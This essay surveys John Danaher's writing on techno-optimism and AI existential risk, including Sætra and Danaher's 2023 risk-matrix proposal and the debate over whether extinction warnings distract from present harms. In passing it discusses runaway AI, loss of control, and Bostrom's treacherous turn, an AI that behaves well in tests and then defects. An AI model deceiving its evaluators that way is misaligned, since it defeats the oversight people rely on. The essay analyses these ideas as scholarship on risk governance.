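Danaher brings up existential threats when he discusses optimism about the future, because even a very good present might be about to get much worse. He mentions climate change and "a range of existential threats", for which he cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* among others. He says awareness of these threats can make optimists conservative, so that they try to preserve what people already have. He does not estimate how likely the threats are.

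Danaher makes optimism depend on institutions partly because technology can be destructive, as the nuclear bomb shows, so having more of it does not justify optimism. He says a society that wants a good future needs institutions that generate ideas, select the ones most likely to make the good prevail, and turn those into working technology. The existing ways of selecting ideas are imperfect because none of them selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail. Markets favour profitable ideas, democracies favour popular ones, scientists look for results that others can replicate, and regulators check whether an idea follows the rules. Selection matters most for a technology that could cause extinction, because one bad choice could leave nobody to correct it. Danaher calls for better incentives but does not say what institutions could reliably reject such a technology.

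Danaher thinks the most serious criticism is that optimism about the future is irrational because nobody can predict technology far ahead. He calls this criticism "in a sense, unassailable" and accepts that it defeats strong optimism about the future. He replies that pessimists cannot predict the future either, and that people who think the present is good can work to keep it that way.

Danaher goes further in his own agency-based version, arguing that technology could help the good to prevail, that this depends partly on collective action, and that people are more likely to succeed if they believe they can. He concludes that they should cultivate this belief and act on it. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, and cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence what happened to them.

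These studies offer limited support. A patient's belief can directly affect their own behavior, but the studies do not show that a society hopeful about technology will govern it well. Hope could also make people careless, which Danaher tries to guard against by rejecting the belief that everything will be fine without effort. He defended optimism again in a reply to the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* (2023).

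### Königs's objection

In *What is Techno-Optimism?*, Königs (2022) argues that Danaher's definition is too demanding, because someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even without any view on whether the good will outweigh the bad overall. He adds that people mainly want to know whether to encourage or restrain technology, and for that they need to know whether it will make things better or worse.

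Danaher's paper had already considered a definition based on improvement. He argued that if the world were very bad and everyone got one extra ice cream a week, it would be slightly better, but nobody would have grounds for optimism. Requiring a substantial improvement would not help, in his view, because the only non-arbitrary threshold is the point at which the good starts to prevail. Königs instead defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that the possible effects of technology, weighted by their probabilities, make its arrival preferable to the status quo. Danaher does not appear to have published a reply.

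Königs gives the example of a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Calling oneself an optimist about it would sound like a cynical joke. He uses the example against a simple improvement definition, but it is also a problem for Danaher, whose table counts someone as a moderate techno-optimist if they give technology an 80% chance of making the good prevail by a moderate distance, even if the other 20% is extinction. The table accounts for how likely the good outcome is, but not for how bad the alternative would be. Königs's definition is therefore more useful for deciding whether to build a dangerous AI, though he admits that it is hard to say how small the risk of extinction would have to be.

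### Possible good and possible disaster

In 2022, Danaher suggested that there may be a "curious asymmetry" between optimism and pessimism. If a good future is merely possible and people can help bring it about, perhaps they ought to be optimistic, because optimism will encourage them to work for it. In 2015, he had asked whether mere possibilities of disaster deserved the weight they received in the AI debate. He seems to hold hopeful possibilities to a lower standard than frightening ones.

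The two positions are consistent as claims about evidence. In 2022, Danaher says that neither optimism nor pessimism about the future is fully warranted without reliable probabilities. He prefers optimism on practical grounds, because he thinks the belief itself can improve the outcome. One of the arguments he set out in 2015 concluded that all AI projects should be shut down. Staying hopeful requires far less sacrifice than that, so it may need less evidence to justify it.

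But fear of a possible disaster can also improve the outcome, by prompting people to prevent it. Danaher relied on this when he hoped that his warning about human passivity would be a "self-undermining prophecy". His practical argument is a reason to prefer hope to resignation, but not to give possible disasters less weight than possible benefits. His conditional optimism is compatible with working for a good future and against a catastrophe at the same time, since institutions that select good ideas also have to reject dangerous ones.

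The positions diverge when the same act could lead to either outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that optimism raises the chance that developers release a superintelligence from 50% to 60%, and that a released system has an 80% chance of doing great good and a 20% chance of causing extinction. Optimism then adds eight percentage points to the chance of great good and two points to the chance of extinction. Danaher's argument includes only the first effect. To decide whether the optimism is worthwhile, people would have to compare the size of the benefit with the size of the loss, which they cannot do just by knowing that both are possible.

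## Short-term and long-term risks together, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Danaher and the Norwegian scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra proposed that people who argue about AI should borrow the methods risk managers routinely use to compare dangers that differ in size and likelihood. The proposal came out of a public quarrel. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in which it called for a six-month pause in AI development and warned of digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

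Many researchers who study the present harms of AI were outraged. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, list five objections that critics raised:

1. The risks are speculative and uncertain.
2. The warnings divert attention from real, short-term harms.
3. The warnings are a strategy for avoiding regulation.
4. They keep people from using AI's positive potential.
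5. The signatories are feeding counterproductive hype.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up trends such as growing inequality. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" and suspected that the extinction statement was an attempt to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

Only the first objection is about whether the danger exists. The third, that companies exploit talk of extinction to fend off regulators, could be true even if the danger is real. Much of the quarrel was therefore about motives and side effects, which the two sides could debate indefinitely without discussing how likely a catastrophe is.

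### The proposal

Sætra and Danaher start from a textbook definition of risk as the probability of an event combined with its consequence. Risk managers often place dangers on a risk matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, to decide which to deal with first. The commentary includes such a chart for society as a whole. Three of its entries are:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
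|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI that causes human extinction | Low | Very high |
| Bias and discrimination | Extremely high | Lower than extinction |
| Environmental harm from data centres | High | Medium or low |

They call the chart a "hypothetical illustration" and say that a proper assessment could put the entries in very different places. Later, in an example about an AI that poisons the water supply, they describe runaway AI as a "low probability risk" without repeating the caveat. They give no number or argument for the placement in either passage, so "low" is at most a working assumption the two authors share, not Danaher's own estimate.

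They use a 1989 article on risk management to describe two mistakes, failing to see real existential risks and imagining ones that don't exist. The Center for AI Safety fears the first mistake, while its critics fear the second. Overlooking an unlikely but real danger could be catastrophic, while exaggerating it could take more resources than the danger warrants and deprive people of many of AI's benefits.

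Two principles are supposed to guard against both mistakes. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level. Alignment means that managers should look at all the risks together and make their responses fit one another, a different sense of the word from giving machines the right goals. Sætra and Danaher compare society to a chemical company that faces toxic spills now and, in the long run, the end of its carbon-intensive business. Competent executives would work on both problems. A government that uses AI could similarly address bias in public services today, watch for a gradual loss of control over water and electricity, and still take some precautions against a runaway system.

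A manager can take a risk seriously without acting on it. The options are to tolerate the risk, treat it by making changes that reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A company might acknowledge the extinction warning but tolerate the risk for now, or it might terminate some of its work, as the open letter's signatories asked. Sætra and Danaher say that transferring a risk is a nice option for corporations but not for society.

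These options come from firms that mostly risk their own future, but a company that tolerates a risk of extinction accepts it on behalf of everyone else. Sætra and Danaher also mention society's usual remedies, which are insurance, legal liability and direct government intervention. Insurance and liability work badly here because after an extinction nobody would be left to pay a claim or bring a lawsuit, although liability might still discourage smaller accidents. To prevent the worst case, the government would have to act beforehand and decide how much evidence justifies acting.

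### What "low likelihood" leaves open

A matrix can hide large disagreements about probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one analyst thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 8 million expected deaths on the first estimate and 80 million on the second. Both analysts could mark the danger "low likelihood, very high impact" and believe that they agreed.

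Judged by expected deaths alone, a nearly certain danger that would kill 20 million people should come before runaway AI on the first estimate and after it on the second, even though runaway AI has the same position on the chart in both cases. A coarse chart can help put both dangers on the agenda, but it can't be used to decide which should come first. The proportionality principle requires at least a rough idea of their size.

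Under the textbook method, managers are supposed to consider how much further they could improve control of each risk, as well as the two axes. A cheap measure that halved the risk of extinction would prevent 4 million expected deaths even on the lower estimate, whereas a larger danger that nobody knows how to reduce might deserve research before a big budget.

### Danaher's question from 2015

The commentary partly answers Danaher's 2015 question about the modal standard. It cites with approval the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon's view that people cannot neglect risks that are "uncertain but not impossible", which is a low standard for considering a danger. Costly measures have to meet a higher standard, because the response must be proportionate to the level of risk.

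This allows a position between the two conclusions of 2015. Someone who accepts a small chance of deception can now support better tests or tighter access to critical infrastructure without supporting a ban.

But to place runaway AI on the chart, an analyst must already know what counts as evidence of its likelihood. Because of the treacherous turn, Bostrom would hardly move the entry after good behaviour in tests, while an engineer who trusts the tests would move it a long way. The commentary offers no way to decide which of them is right. Sætra and Danaher quote a textbook warning that existential threats are often extremely difficult to identify and evaluate. They reply that major organisations include unlikely, high-impact dangers in their risk reports anyway. Their example is the US National Intelligence Council, which listed runaway AI among existential risks in 2021, but listing a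 danger is much easier than estimating its probability.

### Whether risk assessment is neutral

Sætra and Danaher discuss at length the objection that assessing risk is itself political. Whoever chooses which risks to assess favours some people's concerns over others', and some scholars deny that there is any objective risk to measure. Sætra and Danaher want the debate to separate the size of a danger from the political consequences of discussing it as a danger. They think both camps could use their framework, since a critic of the extinction warnings can use it to argue that the other side gives one risk too much weight and the rest too little.

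Sætra and Danaher do not expect to persuade everyone. The linguist Emily Bender had written that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a former guest on Danaher's podcast, went further and linked the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher suspect that such critics would refuse to fill in a matrix. They see a perhaps slim chance of a truce on particular policies, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. They take this idea from Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas.

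AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, later made a fuller case against this kind of reasoning. It criticised longtermism, which it defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists calculate them. If people count virtually endless future generations, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only the present. The calculations leave out things that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and basic rights, but look neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad. On this view, real dialogue is impossible while one side's method is "designed to override the other".

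The matrix partly escapes this criticism because it has a top category for impact, so the impact assigned to extinction cannot grow without limit and outweigh everything else. That top category is also why the matrix could not rank the dangers in the example above. Anyone who replaces the categories with numbers must decide whether to count only the eight billion people now alive or also those who might live later. This moral decision can change the result far more than the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Sætra and Danaher's separation of the evaluation from the politics is hardest to maintain when making it.

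Loi and colleagues also complain that probabilities for superintelligence are falsely precise, because they come from polls of experts about something that has never happened rather than from repeated trials, as with coin flips. This is a good reason to report a wide range of estimates, but it doesn't make the danger small, and a government that declines to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to prepare. Loi and colleagues do not reject quantitative methods altogether. AlgorithmWatch itself develops assessments that compare risks to fundamental rights, states the limits of the method and includes views from different groups.

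Their most useful suggestion for a risk matrix is that one risk can contribute to another. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make societies worse at coordinating, which could leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. Bias would then be a short-term harm that also contributes to a long-term one. A chart that gives each risk its own box does not show this connection, although the alignment principle requires managers to look for it. Danaher's earlier worries about algocracy would fit the same chain.

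### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The second objection on the list is the most studied. Sætra and Danaher accept that if public and regulatory attention is scarce, the other side needs to answer the critics' argument. They mention the conclusion that it "might be morally right to suppress certain approaches". They think the two sides could settle the matter through discussion, perhaps by agreeing to acknowledge the extinction risk but tolerate it, or by finding that attention is less scarce than it seems. They offer no evidence on how scarce it is.

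Torben Swoboda and six co-authors assess the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct it as the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects that draw attention away from present harms: more hype and investment, the dominance of technology executives in policy debates, corporate messaging about future risks, and legislation aimed at future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

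The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the alarm and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs may exist, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do little against an existential risk. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter.

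Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why the effect could go either way. If AI safety and AI ethics compete for a fixed amount of attention, more for one means less for the other. But alarm about extinction could also make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, which might benefit AI ethics. He cites a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose considerably in the months after the two public warnings. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support work on ethical problems.

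Häggström does not call any of this evidence conclusive. Grunewald's result shows that interest in ethics grew, but it might have grown faster without the warnings, since ChatGPT was drawing attention to every aspect of AI. Friedrich's experiment avoids that problem, but it measured support among test subjects rather than how legislators use their time or foundations their money. AlgorithmWatch notes that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but this would show displacement only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The evidence so far counts against a strong version of the distraction argument but is consistent with a weak one.

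Even a clear finding would not end the dispute. If existential risk is only "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI critic Meredith Whittaker called it, then any money spent on it is wasted, however much the ethicists receive. If the risk is substantial, working on it may justify some loss of attention elsewhere. Häggström makes this point and argues that the risk is real. He also criticises AI ethicists for seldom explaining why they think it is not.

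### When the long term begins

Häggström also objects to the commentary's vocabulary. He names Sætra and Danaher among those who distinguish near-term from long-term issues and argues that the terms have become misleading. In a leading 2020 forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of three decades until transformative AI. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He says that calling something "long-term" invites confusion when many leading experts think it may happen within the decade, and he proposes giving up the term. Neither Sætra nor Danaher appears to have replied.

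This criticism doesn't affect the matrix, because neither of its axes is time, but the advice that goes with it is more vulnerable. A chemical company can deal with today's spills while it slowly plans a new business, but if the threat to its business is five years away, the two tasks compete for the same managers and budget. Tolerating a risk "for now" also becomes a bigger decision when there may be little time to change course.

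A likelihood also means little without a time period. A constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year adds up to about 1% over ten years, so the two analysts in the earlier example could have been describing the same danger. Sætra and Danaher do not specify in their chart what period "low" refers to.

### Danaher's podcasts in 2023

During this debate, Danaher devoted a series of podcast episodes to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In March 2023 he interviewed Häggström for episode *103* (2023) of *Philosophical Disquisitions*, "GPT: How worried should we be?". Häggström's 2024 essay shows that he is very worried. In his description of the episode, Danaher asks what risks the models "pose or presage" and whether people are developing them recklessly, but he does not give his own answer. That spring he also talked about the speed of AI development and the risks and opportunities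 of GPT with Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015 and was by then head of policy research at OpenAI.

In June, a few weeks before he and Sætra submitted their commentary, Danaher talked to Maas about the open letter's main demand in episode *110* (2023), "Can we pause AI Development?". Danaher says in his introduction that many people doubt it is possible to slow a technology down, and that Maas has studied historical cases in which it apparently worked. The optimism about restraint comes from Maas, who gave a seminar on the subject that April. The seminar notice, Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2023), describes a "surprisingly diverse historical track record" of delay and restraint, even for technologies that looked strategically promising. If Maas is right, terminating a dangerous line of research is more realistic than the letter's critics assumed. But past restraint does not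 show that companies and governments would hold back from AI, given how much they expect to gain from it.

In September Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm, his co-host on a series called *This Is Technology Ethics*, devoted an episode to value alignment and control. The notes for *TITE 3* define these as getting technology to fit our values and making sure it "doesn't do something terrible". The hosts began with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Petrov prevented a possible catastrophe by refusing to trust a machine that had no goals of its own. The reading list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Danaher evidently still considered Bostrom's book worth reading, but the recommendation doesn't show whether he accepted its argument. The hosts returned to the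 dispute over short-term and long-term risks in a question-and-answer episode at the end of 2023.

### Since 2024

Danaher is not known to have discussed the subject since that episode, or to have written a paper about it since the commentary, which the journal accepted on 17 August 2023. The 2024 and 2025 titles on his university's list of publications are about other topics. He and Nyholm wrote two papers on digital duplicates, which are AI imitations of particular people. He also wrote about generative AI and norms of equality, and he and Anil Sena Bayindir argued that the law should recognise AI as an inventor.

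Pondering AI's September 2024 interview, *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, comes closest to the themes of the commentary. Danaher explained a dilemma named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in the early 1980s. When a technology is new, people can still control it easily but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is much harder to control. Danaher gave the example of smartphones, which schools could easily have set rules for in 2007, but nobody knew then that they would want to, and now parents as well as children depend on them. When the interviewer suggested that this was an argument against companies that want regulators to wait, he answered cautiously that "it's very hard to know" and that smartphones have clear benefits too.

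The dilemma is sharper for a technology that could cause extinction, because knowledge of its effects, which usually comes late, might come too late to be useful. Danaher did not draw that conclusion when he discussed smartphones, but he did take irreversibility seriously in a smaller matter. According to the programme's summary of *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, he declined to have a digital duplicate made of himself and stressed how hard it is to reduce the risks once a duplicate has been released. His current view of AI catastrophe is not known.
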